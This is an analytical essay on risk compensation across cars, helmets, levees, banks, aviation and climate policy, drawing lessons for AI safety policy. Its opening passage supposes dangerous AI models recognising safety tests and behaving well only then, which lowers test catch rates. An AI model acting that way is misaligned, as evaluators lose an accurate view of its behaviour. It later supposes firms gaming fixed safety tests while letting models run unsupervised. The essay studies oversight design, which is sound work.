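An evaluation is informative if a dangerous system would probably fail it. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test passes every safe system. If the test catches 82 percent of dangerous systems, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 2 percent. If dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well, it might catch only 22 percent, and a pass would lower the chance only to 8 percent. A manager who assumes the higher catch rate when the lower one is true makes the same mistake as the company that sold its model to five groups of customers.

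A developer could estimate the catch rate by running the test on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. It could check how easily its own models recognise the test, which Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure. It could also check how closely the score follows general capability, which Ren and colleagues want reported for every new safety test.

Even a test with a high catch rate gives no information about dangers it doesn't cover. Guest and colleagues imagine a model that is trained not to help with viruses but would still help someone use another kind of pathogen. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known dangers, using methods fixed in advance. Only 72 spelled out their own blind spots.

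Most of the 210 also relied on simple pass rates, which ignore how often a danger arises. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 98 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95 percent of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests are also more common, so by this method the model would let one through about six times as often as a request about self-harm.

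*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers state which decision a score is meant to inform before they draw conclusions from it. For a developer, that would mean stating, before running the test, which result would stop a release. Otherwise, managers who want to release the model can explain away a bad result and still cite a good one as proof of safety.

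## How much do individuals offset safer equipment?

The models of how AI developers behave can produce almost any offset share, because they depend on numbers that nobody has measured. But researchers have spent about fifty years measuring how people respond to safer cars, helmets and medical protection. Most of the better studies find that people lose little of the benefit by taking more risks. The main exceptions are improvements that drivers can feel, such as better brakes and faster acceleration.

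### The dispute over Peltzman's data

Peltzman's 1975 paper found that US death rates were no lower than he would have expected without the new car-safety rules, which implies an offset share of about 100 percent. In his later account, Peltzman asked a research assistant to estimate the benefit of seat belts, the assistant couldn't find any, and further investigation then pointed to drivers' behaviour as the explanation.

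The result depends heavily on the prediction. Suppose the rules cut deaths from 100 to 90, but the model wrongly predicts that there would have been only 90 deaths without them. The rules then appear to have saved no lives, and it looks as if drivers have offset the whole benefit.

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed Peltzman's equations for the trend in deaths and found them too unstable to use for predictions. It also argued that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. His conclusions about young drivers didn't match their accident record.

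Other researchers looked for the same effect in better data. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) examined 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years.

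Robertson also found that the regulated cars had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. If their drivers had become more reckless, these collisions should have increased. This doesn't completely rule out compensation, because some of the rules, such as the dual-brake requirement, could directly prevent collisions with pedestrians.

Peltzman (1975) made a weaker claim in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". That description would fit an offset share of 10 percent as well as one of 100 percent.

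### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because US states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997. Because a driver's belt can't directly protect people outside the car, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should rise if belts make people drive more recklessly.

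A simple comparison between states is misleading, probably because people are more careful to wear seat belts where the roads are dangerous. States where more people wear belts have more deaths inside cars, even though belts protect the people wearing them. These states also have more deaths outside cars, which some earlier researchers had taken as evidence of compensation.

Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by comparing each state with itself over time and using only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. A primary law, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. A secondary law, which lets police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping them for something else, raised it by about 11. The extra belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

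That doesn't show the effect was zero. In their linear model, about 13 more people died outside cars for every 100 lives that belts saved inside them. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 fewer deaths to 40 more, treating the 100 as exact. The 100 is already net of any drivers who died because a belt made them reckless, so the estimated offset covers only harm to other people. A logarithmic version suggests a slight fall in deaths outside cars. The results therefore count strongly against a full offset but don't rule out an offset of a quarter.

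The US road safety agency estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav put the figure at 1,500 to 3,000. Putting these numbers into the offset formula gives an offset of 46 to 73 percent. But Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to the agency's method, which inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes instead of from roadside surveys. If they are right, the agency's estimate was too high, and most of the apparent offset does not come from changes in driver behaviour.

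One of Cohen and Einav's results on seat belt laws looks like compensation. In a logarithmic model relating deaths directly to the laws, primary laws were associated with about 9 percent more deaths outside cars and about 6 percent fewer inside. About 5,000 people a year were dying outside cars and 35,000 inside, so nationally this would mean about 440 more deaths outside and 2,070 fewer inside, offsetting about a fifth of the lives saved. Cohen and Einav doubt that the rise reflects compensation, because it disappears in the linear model and belt use itself shows no such effect.

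Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis, extended it to 2019, and found that primary laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Their main models show no effect on deaths outside cars, and the rise in the logarithmic model was no longer statistically significant.

Their results are less reassuring when they give populous states more weight. In the data up to 1997, when states upgraded from a secondary to a primary law, deaths outside cars rose by more than twice as much as deaths inside fell. That would be a backfire, but only six states had upgraded by then. With the data up to 2019, the standard method shows a clear fall inside cars and no significant rise outside, though a newer method still shows one.

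When Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Researchers recorded drivers' speeds, following distances, left turns in front of oncoming traffic and whether they stopped at amber lights. These behaviors changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways.

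The traffic researcher Leonard Evans reviewed the earlier evidence in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. His estimates imply an offset share between −20 and 10 percent for compulsory seat belts. He thought people were slightly more likely to become careful than careless, perhaps because fastening a seat belt reminds them that they might crash.

### Brakes, tyres and acceleration

Drivers respond much more to improvements in a car's performance. Evans and Herman (1976) asked drivers waiting at a junction on a private road to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching car. The researchers switched the waiting car between normal and reduced acceleration. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, but they used 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. They therefore offset 74 percent of the gain, measured in safety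 margin rather than crashes.

Swedish drivers responded less to studded tyres, which grip icy roads better. Rumar and colleagues (1976) secretly measured speeds on a bend and found that cars with studs went faster. The studded cars still had a larger margin before they would skid, so the drivers used only part of the extra grip.

In the best-known trial of this kind, Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm (1987) randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, which makes the car easier to steer and usually shortens its stopping distance. An earlier German analysis of crash records had predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. According to Evans, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall change.

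The offset share was therefore about 100 percent measured by the number of crashes, but probably lower measured by harm, because the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. The drivers seem to have become less careful on snow and ice.

Random assignment matters because drivers who choose safer equipment may differ from those who don't. German insurers found that cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often, but risk-takers may have been more likely to buy them. The economists Winston, Maheshri and Mannering studied airbags and anti-lock brakes and concluded that drivers offset the benefit. But the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2010 that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37 percent less likely to be in a fatal crash. Careful riders may have been more likely to buy those motorcycles.

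If people take less care in safer cars, they should take more care in more dangerous ones. In a collision between two small cars, each driver is 2.35 times as likely to be killed or badly hurt as in a collision between two large ones. Yet Evans found that collisions between small cars caused 30 percent fewer injuries and deaths than collisions between large cars, relative to the number of each registered. Small cars would therefore have to hit each other about 70 percent less often than large cars. That difference seems too big to come from caution alone, and people who like to drive fast may also prefer large cars.

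The clearest example of a safety measure that may have backfired is the painted crosswalk. Herms (1972) compared 400 painted crosswalks with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Cars hit 177 people in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the others. More people used the painted ones, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans concludes that the paint made pedestrians feel safer although approaching drivers were no more careful. Alternatively, the two groups of pedestrians may have differed, for example if elderly people preferred the painted crosswalks.

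### Motor racing

In NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, researchers can count accidents and injuries separately. In a 2010 paper quoted by Econlib, the economists Pope and Tollison report that safety improvements almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race increased.

This is the pattern Peltzman described for ordinary roads, with more accidents that each do less harm. But the extra accidents offset very little of the reduction in serious injuries, since hardly any serious injuries still occurred. Counting only accidents would make the equipment seem to have failed. Studies that report only accidents, such as the simplest accounts of the Munich trial, can therefore overstate compensation.

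Racing may also be a poor guide to everyday driving. Evans notes that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died about 1,400 times as often per mile as ordinary drivers. He doubts that the same reasoning governs behaviour at such different levels of danger.

### Helmets

In a laboratory experiment, Gamble and Walker asked 80 adults to wear either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap while playing a computer game. Players pumped up a balloon and tried not to burst it. People in helmets pumped the balloons up more, even though a helmet gives no protection in the game. This suggests that feeling protected can make people bolder in general, but it doesn't show that they would cycle more dangerously.

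Effects in field studies are smaller and less consistent. In a French trial, Messiah and colleagues made 621 video recordings of 587 cyclists. Men rode 2.4 kilometres an hour faster with a helmet, while women's speed did not differ. The researchers thought the men's extra speed was unlikely to cancel out the helmet's protection. In Norway, Fyhri and colleagues found that regular helmet users rode more slowly without their helmets. People who didn't normally wear one rode at the same speed either way, so giving somebody a helmet may affect their speed less than taking away one they are used to.

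Other road users may respond too. Walker found that drivers in England passed about 8.5 centimetres closer to him when he wore a helmet. In a later analysis, Olivier disputed whether this affected safety, since drivers still left more than a metre.

In a meta-analysis of skiing studies, Russell, Christie and Hagel found no link between wearing a helmet and severe injuries, high speed or difficult runs, after adjusting for other differences between skiers. Many helmet studies rely on people's own reports of how fast they went. They also compare people who chose to wear a helmet with people who didn't. If cautious people are more likely to choose helmets, the comparison could hide some compensation.

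Motorcycle helmet laws even seem to reduce crashes. One analysis of US state laws estimated a fall of 18 to 32 percent, which would be a negative offset share if it came from riders taking more care. But some people may ride less if they have to wear a helmet.

### Medical protection

The evidence on whether HIV prevention leads people to take more risks is mixed. Male circumcision lowers a man's chance of catching the virus, so it might lead men to use condoms less or have more partners. A review of 15 studies of men who have sex with men found neither change. But condoms may encourage riskier sex. A 2007 article in the *Lancet* argued that they do for some people, including those who intend to use one but don't.

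Child-resistant medicine bottles have caused a similar dispute. Wilde argued that the bottles had failed because parents became careless about where they kept them. His critics reply that poisoning deaths among young Canadians fell by 47 percent over the 35 years after 1962. But deaths from other childhood injuries fell by roughly as much, so the trend doesn't show how well the bottles worked or how parents responded.

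### The measurements together

| Safety change | Test | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| US car rules of the 1960s | Actual deaths compared with Peltzman's prediction | About 100%, but later studies find little or none |
| Seat-belt laws | State death rates, 1983–1997 | 13% from deaths outside cars, with a range of −13 to 40% |
| Seat-belt laws | Evans's review of earlier studies | −20 to 10% |
| Faster acceleration | Drivers judging when to cross a road | 74% of the safety margin |
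| Studded tyres | Speeds on a Swedish bend | Between 0 and 100% |
| Anti-lock brakes | Munich taxis, assigned at random | About 100% of crashes, less of the harm |
| Painted crosswalks | 400 painted and 400 unpainted | Over 100%, if the paint caused the difference |
| NASCAR safety improvements | Accidents and injuries | Close to 0% for serious injuries, despite more accidents |
| Cycle helmets | French trial | Above 0% for men and about 0% for women, judging by speed |
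| Circumcision against HIV | Review of 15 studies | About 0%, judging by reported behaviour |

### The sceptics and the problem of delay

Tim Requarth, a sceptic, accepts in Slate's *The Insidious Idea About "Safety" That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* that individuals sometimes compensate, but says this rarely, if ever, cancels out the benefits of an effective rule. He also thinks the idea of risk compensation appeals to opponents of regulation because it lets them dismiss any safety rule without looking at the evidence. At its worst, he writes, it is "kneejerk libertarianism masquerading as fundamental insight into human nature". People used the risk compensation argument against safety equipment on trains in the nineteenth century.

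Sceptics have good reason to reject Wilde's theory that people always return to the same level of risk. Evans points out that Americans died in traffic about ten times as often per mile travelled in 1921 as in 1988. In the 1980s, some rural main roads were about nine times as deadly per mile as urban interstates. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, not per mile, but differences in speed are far too small to explain these gaps.

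Defenders of risk compensation can reply, as Trammell does, that people take time to notice a safety improvement. If drivers gradually became more reckless, the benefit of a primary seat-belt law should shrink over time, but Anderson and colleagues found that it grew. Deaths inside cars were about 5 percent lower in the year a law took effect and nearly 9 percent lower after four years or more, with no significant change in deaths outside cars.

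Some responses are also much faster than this reply assumes. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, drivers became so careful that motor insurance claims fell by 40 percent. Claims returned to normal within about six weeks, and deaths after about two years. An effect that took more than a few years to appear would be unusual for something as familiar as driving.

More seriously, weak measures can hide a moderate effect. There are few deaths outside cars, so their number varies a lot from year to year. Cohen and Einav also looked at total accidents and found no effect, but they had data for only 17 states over six years, and many minor crashes never reach police records. The belt studies are therefore much stronger evidence against a large offset than against a small one.

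### When people offset the most

Evans compared 24 changes to cars and roads and found that drivers respond mostly to the ones they can notice. He found no measurable response to hidden improvements, such as steel beams inside car doors. He expected people to offset part of the benefit of better brakes, tyres and headlights, which they can feel or see every time they drive.

Evans also found that people respond more to a change in the chance of crashing than to a change in how bad a crash would be. Death in a crash is so unlikely on any one trip that making it less likely hardly affects how people drive. By contrast, a good chance of a $20 fine does slow them down. Most of the features in Peltzman's study only reduce the harm in a crash, so on Evans's account, drivers should have responded to them very little.

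NASCAR is an exception, because its drivers had more accidents with safer equipment, even though its main benefit was to make serious injury less likely. Winning a race is worth much more than arriving at work a minute early, so the same protection can lead a racing driver to take risks that a commuter would not.

To offset safer equipment, people also need an easy way to take more risk. A driver can speed up as soon as the car feels more stable. An airline pilot knows that landing is more dangerous than cruising but can do little to make the two equally safe.

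These conditions are a rule of thumb, since Evans classified many of the 24 changes by judgment, but they suggest which AI users are most likely to compensate. A programmer whose coding assistant starts making fewer mistakes will probably notice, can save hours by checking less of its work, and can stop checking immediately. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is more like the beam inside the car door, because most customers will never notice it. But the company that installed the filter knows about it and decides how widely to sell the model.

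## How much do firms and governments outside AI offset safety gains?

Housebuilders, banks and airlines can pay specialists to work out how much extra risk a safety improvement allows, and then plan around the answer for years, whether or not anyone feels safer. AI developers can do the same, so these organisations are probably a better guide to their behaviour than motorists are. But researchers have studied these organisations less than motorists, and often report only how an organisation responded, not how much of the safety gain the response cancelled.

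### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps floodwater off the land behind it. Because the land is safer, builders may put more houses on it, and a flood that gets over the levee then does more damage.

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared changes in US housebuilding on land that gained a levee with changes on land that had none. New levees raised the rate of building by more than 50 percent. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

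A 50 percent increase in new building can offset much less than half of a levee's protection. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses on a floodplain, each worth $200,000, and a 2 percent chance each year of a flood that destroys them all. A levee cuts the chance to 0.5 percent. Builders would add 200 houses without the levee, but they add 300 with it. With 200 new houses, the levee would cut the expected loss from $4.8 million a year to $1.2 million. With 300, the expected loss is $1.3 million a year, so the extra houses offset about 3 percent of the reduction.

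If the land had been empty to begin with, the same response would have offset about 17 percent. The levee would have cut the expected loss from $800,000 to $200,000, and the 100 extra houses would have raised it to $300,000.

The levee doesn't stop the rarest floods. In the example, floods big enough to get over it still have a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, and each one now destroys 1,300 houses instead of 1,200. On the empty land, it destroys 300 instead of 200. A misuse filter could have the same effect if it stops careless amateurs but not skilled attackers. Selling the model more widely might offset little of the filter's everyday benefit and still make the worst outcome more likely, because a larger number of skilled attackers could use the model.

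Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, followed neighbourhoods in US cities from 1940 to 2010. The Flood Control Act of 1936 had started a building programme that protected about 5 percent of the country's land. In one test, they compared neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the official boundary of the protected area. Flood risk changes gradually across that line, but the official label changes at once, so they treat a jump in house prices there as a response to the label.

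In 1940, houses in areas that levees would later protect were worth 15 to 21 percent less than houses just outside those areas. Their values later caught up, and in some comparisons moved ahead. The results for population are less clear. The comparison at the boundary suggests that protected areas became more crowded. In a broader comparison within counties, protected areas had more people and housing for about four decades, but fewer people and less housing by 2000 and 2010. So levees don't always bring more people, although they seem to make the homes behind them more valuable. *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (Longenecker, 2019), a study of eight US cities, also found that levees were associated with a higher value of homes at risk.

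Ouazad and Kahn also simulated what happens when a government pays for a levee once and then lets it wear away. More than fifty years later, the levee still affected where people lived. Residents gained at first but lost later as the protection declined. AI customers may also be slow to reverse their decisions. A hospital that has reorganised its wards around an AI system can't easily go back if the safeguards stop working.

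Builders may also respond to protection that doesn't exist yet, a problem the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. People build on an unprotected floodplain because they know that once enough houses are there, the government will find it worthwhile to build a levee. They wouldn't build if they were sure it never would. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulation, a government that can't commit itself in advance builds a much larger levee system than one that can, and three to four times as many people move onto the floodplain. That figure comes from a model, so it is less certain than the measured changes in prices. An AI company could similarly sell an unreliable system to power stations, expecting the government to help secure it once the country depended on it.

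In *Levees*, Vinnakota and Ziff (2023) studied 165 US levees and found that flood insurance take-up fell by 20 percent after construction. Finishing a levee doesn't by itself change the price of insurance or the rules on who must buy it, so households were probably responding to the lower risk.

The price of flood insurance and the rules on buying it change only if the federal government accredits the levee, certifying that it meets certain engineering standards. Accreditation makes insurance cheaper but relaxes the requirement to buy it. Vinnakota and Ziff found no further change in take-up, perhaps because these two effects cancelled out. Their result casts some doubt on Longenecker's earlier conclusion that accreditation leaves homeowners more vulnerable by ending compulsory insurance.

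A household that drops its insurance bears more of the loss from a flood, although the flood itself is no more destructive. In a later summary, Vinnakota and Ziff estimate that each mile of levee prevents $5.7 million of expected damage and reduces spending on insurance by $1.2 million. They calculate that a levee pays for itself in 10 to 50 years.

Some of the building on floodplains might have happened even without flood protection. The economists Lin, McDermott and Michaels found that along the whole US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, net new construction between 1990 and 2010 was about the same in places prone to flooding and rising seas as in safer places. In densely built areas, it was higher in the places at risk. They find this hard to explain by moral hazard or ignorance alone, and suggest that people accept the danger to live near a city. Similarly, a wave of AI releases after a safety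 advance might result more from customer demand than from the advance.

### Banks with insured deposits

Deposit insurance repays people if their bank fails, so they have less reason to rush to withdraw their money when they hear a rumour. This prevents some failures, but it also gives depositors less reason to choose a careful bank.

Suppose a careful bank pays 3 percent interest and never fails. A reckless bank pays 4 percent, but has a 5 percent chance of failing within the year, in which case its depositors would lose half their money. Without insurance, the reckless bank offers an average return of only 1.3 percent, so most people choose the careful one. If an insurer repays the deposits of a failed bank in full, but without interest, the average return at the reckless bank rises to 3.8 percent, and most people choose it instead.

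Several US states insured deposits in the early twentieth century, before the federal government did. Their laws covered only some of the banks in each state, so *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) could compare insured banks with uninsured ones. As the First World War pushed up world farm prices, the insured banks took on more risk and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. When prices fell after the war, the insured systems collapsed, with especially high losses.

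The Cato Institute's research summary *Stealing Deposits* adds that deposits flowed most strongly to insured banks in the counties most affected by rising prices. The banks mostly used the money to make new loans, apparently betting that prices would stay high. Depositors seem to have trusted the insurance to protect them, but they lost money when the insurance systems collapsed.

This looks like a backfire, since the insured banks did worse than the uninsured ones. But the evidence comes from a single boom and bust, and all the insured banks were exposed to the same farm prices. Deposit insurance might have done better in calmer times, or where banks lent to a wider range of businesses.

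Comparisons between countries give mixed results, but most, including Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), find that deposit insurance leads banks to take more risk and makes banking crises more likely. These results are harder to interpret than the comparison between American banks because countries with fragile banks may be more likely to introduce insurance.

Before the deposit insurance, depositors restrained the banks by threatening to take their money elsewhere. A government certificate for AI models could remove a similar restraint if customers trusted it enough to stop testing the models themselves. The uninsured banks lost deposits, and an AI developer that stayed cautious might similarly lose customers to certified but riskier rivals.

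### Banks rescued in 2008 and 2009

During the financial crisis, the US government put money into banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program. This gave them more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, compared banks that received rescue money with others that had applied for it but did not receive it. After the rescue, the banks that received the money made riskier loans and moved into riskier securities. They looked safer by the capital ratios that regulators use, but became more volatile and more likely to default.

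The capital ratios didn't show the added risk because the banks mostly took it within the same class of asset. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to businesses and has $8 million of capital, so it fails if it loses more than 8 percent of its loans. The government adds $4 million, which the bank uses to pay off some of its debts. Now it fails only if it loses more than 12 percent. The bank then replaces its loans with riskier ones that pay more interest, and every loss is 50 percent larger. A bad year that would have cost it 8 percent of its loans now costs it 12 percent, so it is exactly as likely to fail as before the rescue, and the offset share is 100 percent. The bank's capital ratio still rises from 8 to 12 percent, because the regulator's formula treats all business loans alike.

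In slides for an early version of *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura reported that the extra risk "more than offset" the fall in borrowing. They measured the net effect by beta, which is how strongly a company's share price moves with the stock market. The rescued banks' beta rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009, which means that when the market fell by 10 percent, their shares fell by about 10 percent instead of about 8. Beta doesn't measure the chance that a bank will fail, so we can't use it to calculate how much of the safety gain was offset. The crisis might also have raised beta at banks that received no money, so the comparison with other applicants is stronger evidence.

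Risk increased more at banks with weaker governance, which Duchin and Sosyura judged by the directors' expertise and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. These banks also made fewer new loans, so they don't seem to have taken the extra risk to help more customers through the crisis.

A later study by Del Viva and colleagues, described in Esade's *Risky business*, covered bank rescues from 1980 to 2014. It also found that rescued institutions took more risk, and that their shares became more like lottery tickets.

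The rescues could have encouraged risk in two ways. The new capital made failure less likely, so banks may have taken more risk in response, which is risk compensation. A bank that had just been rescued might also have expected another rescue, which is moral hazard. The two effects are hard to separate because the same banks received the capital and a reason to expect another rescue.

The rescued banks are probably the most worrying of these comparisons for AI. If a regulator judged an AI company by a fixed set of safety tests, the company could improve its scores and take more risk in ways the tests don't measure, for example by letting its models run unsupervised on its own computers.

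### Aircraft flying closer together

Airlines and regulators sometimes openly decide to use up part of a safety gain. Aircraft cruising between 29,000 and 41,000 feet used to stay at least 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters, which measure height, were not accurate enough for a smaller gap. Once altimeters improved, regulators halved the gap to 1,000 feet, which raised the number of cruising levels from 7 to 13.

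The extra flight levels brought large benefits. ICAO's *AFI RVSM PISC Core Document* (2008), a plan for African airspace from the UN's aviation agency, describes them as the most cost-effective way to handle growing traffic. They let more aircraft fly at the heights where they burn less fuel.

Before anyone introduced the new spacing, an ICAO panel had set two conditions for calling it safe:

- Vertical collisions from all causes must account for no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours.
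- Collisions due to height-keeping systems must account for no more than 2.5 of those 5.

Aviation authorities call the first figure the target level of safety. The second figure covers technical risk, which includes errors by altimeters and autopilots, turbulence, and the way crews respond to collision alarms. The rest is operational risk, such as a controller clearing an aircraft to the wrong level. An airspace with a technical risk of 3 and an operational risk of 1 would fail, even though its total of 4 is below the limit, because low operational risk can't make up for excess technical risk.

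According to the FAA's *RVSM Safety and ASE* (2017), aircraft flew 9.8 million hours over the continental United States in 2015. At that level of traffic, the limit of 5 fatal accidents per billion hours allows about one every 20 years.

Checking a limit like that by counting accidents would take decades, so monitoring agencies estimate the risk with a mathematical model developed by ICAO. They measure how accurately aircraft keep to their assigned heights, collect reports of aircraft that strayed to the wrong level, and take a sample of traffic every December. The model combines these data into an expected number of fatal accidents per flight hour.

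The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) put the technical risk for 2023 at 0.101 per billion hours and the operational risk at 1.41. Together they are less than a third of the limit, and human and procedural errors make up more than 90 percent of that total.

These operational errors matter more at the new spacing. Under the old rules, an aircraft that strayed 1,000 feet from its assigned level was still 1,000 feet from the next level, but now it would be at a level that another aircraft may be using. Better altimeters made the closer spacing possible but did not prevent mistakes by controllers and pilots, so the limit has to cover every cause of collision.

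Some airspace exceeds the risk limit. Before Africa adopted the new spacing, Moek and Smeltink (2005) estimated that the total risk there would be above the limit, and said the authorities would have to take significant measures to reduce it. NAARMO, the North American monitoring agency, found that an airspace it assessed exceeded the limit in 2023. It had received 63 reports of aircraft flying at the wrong level, for a total of 48 minutes. Exceeding the limit doesn't automatically restore the old spacing, so the limit works only if someone acts on the result.

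These assessments compare the risk with the limit. They don't estimate what the risk would have been with new altimeters and the old spacing, so we can't calculate an offset share. The share could be high, since the regulators deliberately halved the distance between aircraft, but the remaining risk is very small.

The limit also applies to each flight hour, not to the total number of accidents. If traffic over the United States doubled and the risk per hour stayed at the limit, the country could expect a fatal accident every 10 years instead of every 20. A limit on an AI model's risk per request would likewise allow the total risk to grow with the number of requests.

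Aviation shows that an industry can use a safety gain to become more productive without letting the risk grow unchecked. But it had some advantages that AI developers lack. The agencies can use cases of aircraft flying at the wrong altitude to estimate the risk of a collision, whereas nobody has a tested model for estimating the chance of a catastrophe from minor AI incidents. Most of the people in danger from a collision have also chosen to fly and benefit from cheaper tickets.

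### Public support for climate policy

Researchers have tested whether hearing about one remedy for climate change makes people less willing to support another. These studies are the closest evidence on whether governments would relax other precautions after a safety advance.

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested whether learning about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, makes people less willing to act on climate change. In a representative sample of 2,284 Americans, they measured whether participants gave money to climate charities and clicked on links to climate petitions. They also asked whether participants supported a carbon tax and meant to reduce their own emissions. Learning about geoengineering had no statistically significant effect.

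A small or noisy experiment can miss an effect, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran an equivalence test. An ordinary test checks whether the data are inconsistent with no effect, while an equivalence test checks whether they are inconsistent with an effect larger than a chosen size. The result supported the conclusion that any effect was negligible.

A much larger experiment, on about 340,000 Facebook users, tested whether messages about carbon removal as well as solar geoengineering changed people's interest in supporting a large environmental charity. Interest could plausibly have risen rather than fallen, since a proposal to dim the sun might alarm people and make them keener to cut emissions. It mostly did not change, although extreme messages or messengers did make a difference.

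Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found a clear effect with a much milder policy. They asked people about a carbon tax and a "nudge", a plan to enrol households in a renewable energy programme unless they opted out. According to Mother Jones' *Support for Climate Change Policies Is a Mile Wide and an Inch Deep* (2019), 70 percent supported the tax at first, but 53 percent did after hearing about the nudge. A second round gave similar results. Mother Jones warns against taking the study too seriously because the samples were only moderately large, but the researchers ran six experiments in all, including one on people involved in making policy.

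The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When the researchers explained how small its effect would be, or how the government could use carbon tax revenue to cut other taxes, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax. According to Carnegie Mellon University, people who learned how little the nudge would achieve were just as willing to support the nudge.

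The effect of losing 17 points of support depends on how support turns into law. Suppose the nudge would cut emissions by 1 percent and the tax would cut them by 10 percent. If the tax's chance of passing equals its support, the nudge lowers the expected cut from the tax by 1.7 points. That is more than the 1 point the nudge achieves, so the offset share is 170 percent. If the tax passes whenever a majority supports it, it passes with or without the nudge, and the offset share is zero.

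It isn't clear why the nudge displaced support when geoengineering did not. Both teams asked about a carbon tax, so the choice of policy doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps people saw the nudge as a cheap substitute that the government could adopt straight away, and geoengineering as distant and rather frightening. If so, politicians might relax more after hearing about a simple AI filter than after hearing about an ambitious plan to control superhuman systems, even if the filter did much less. But most of these experiments measured the opinions of ordinary people shortly after they read something. They are weak evidence of what ministers and officials do over several years while lobbyists urge them to loosen the rules.

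### Organisations compared with individuals

| Safety gain | What people or firms did | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| New levees | Builders put up houses over 50% faster | A few percent or much more, depending on how many houses were already there |
| State deposit insurance | Insured banks took more risk, then had especially high losses | Probably over 100% in this boom and bust |
| Government capital for US banks | Banks made riskier loans and investments | Possibly over 100%, but measured by share prices |
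| Better altimeters | Regulators halved the gap between aircraft | Unknown, but under a fixed limit on risk |
| News of geoengineering | People supported climate action as much as before | About 0% |
| Green energy nudge | Support for a carbon tax fell from 70 to 53% | 0% if the tax still passes, possibly over 100% if it doesn't |

The banks seem to have offset much more of the safety gain than drivers did with seat belts, though organisations don't always offset more than individuals. Drivers bear much of the danger themselves, while a bank's losses beyond what its owners invested fall on its depositors, its insurer or the taxpayer. The banks also had more to gain by taking risks.

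Organisations can also respond to improvements that an individual would not notice. Drivers didn't react to steel beams hidden inside their car doors, but a bank knows how much capital it has, and an airline knows how accurate its altimeters are. So one of the main reasons individuals offset so little doesn't apply to organisations.

On the other hand, organisations have more people who can object. Duchin and Sosyura found that stronger governance was associated with a smaller increase in risk, and they regard governance as a substitute for loose federal regulation. An AI company's board might play the same role, but only if the directors understood the technology and could overrule the chief executive.

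Regulation affected the outcome in most of these cases, and sometimes made it worse. Bank regulators measured capital but not the risk of individual loans, so banks could take more risk without appearing to. Aviation regulators limited the total risk of collision from all causes. This approach is more reliable, but they could use it only because they had a way to estimate the risk.

Safety rules that apply only above a threshold can move risk to just below it. US flood policy treats land with at least a 1 percent yearly chance of flooding as high-risk, and anyone with a federally backed mortgage there must buy insurance. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* found that 24 percent of developed land in the country lies within 250 metres of the edge of this zone, although floods often reach beyond it. That share alone doesn't prove that the rule caused the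 building, since people have always settled near rivers. But an AI company would have a similar reason to build models just below the threshold for extra safety rules.

Governments can also reduce moral hazard by refusing to subsidise the risk. In 1982, the US government removed federal incentives to build on designated parts of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Economists who compared these areas with similar stretches of coast estimate that the change cut development density by 85 percent. Development in neighbouring areas rose by 20 percent, so some of the building had moved there.

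### Why no single percentage applies to AI

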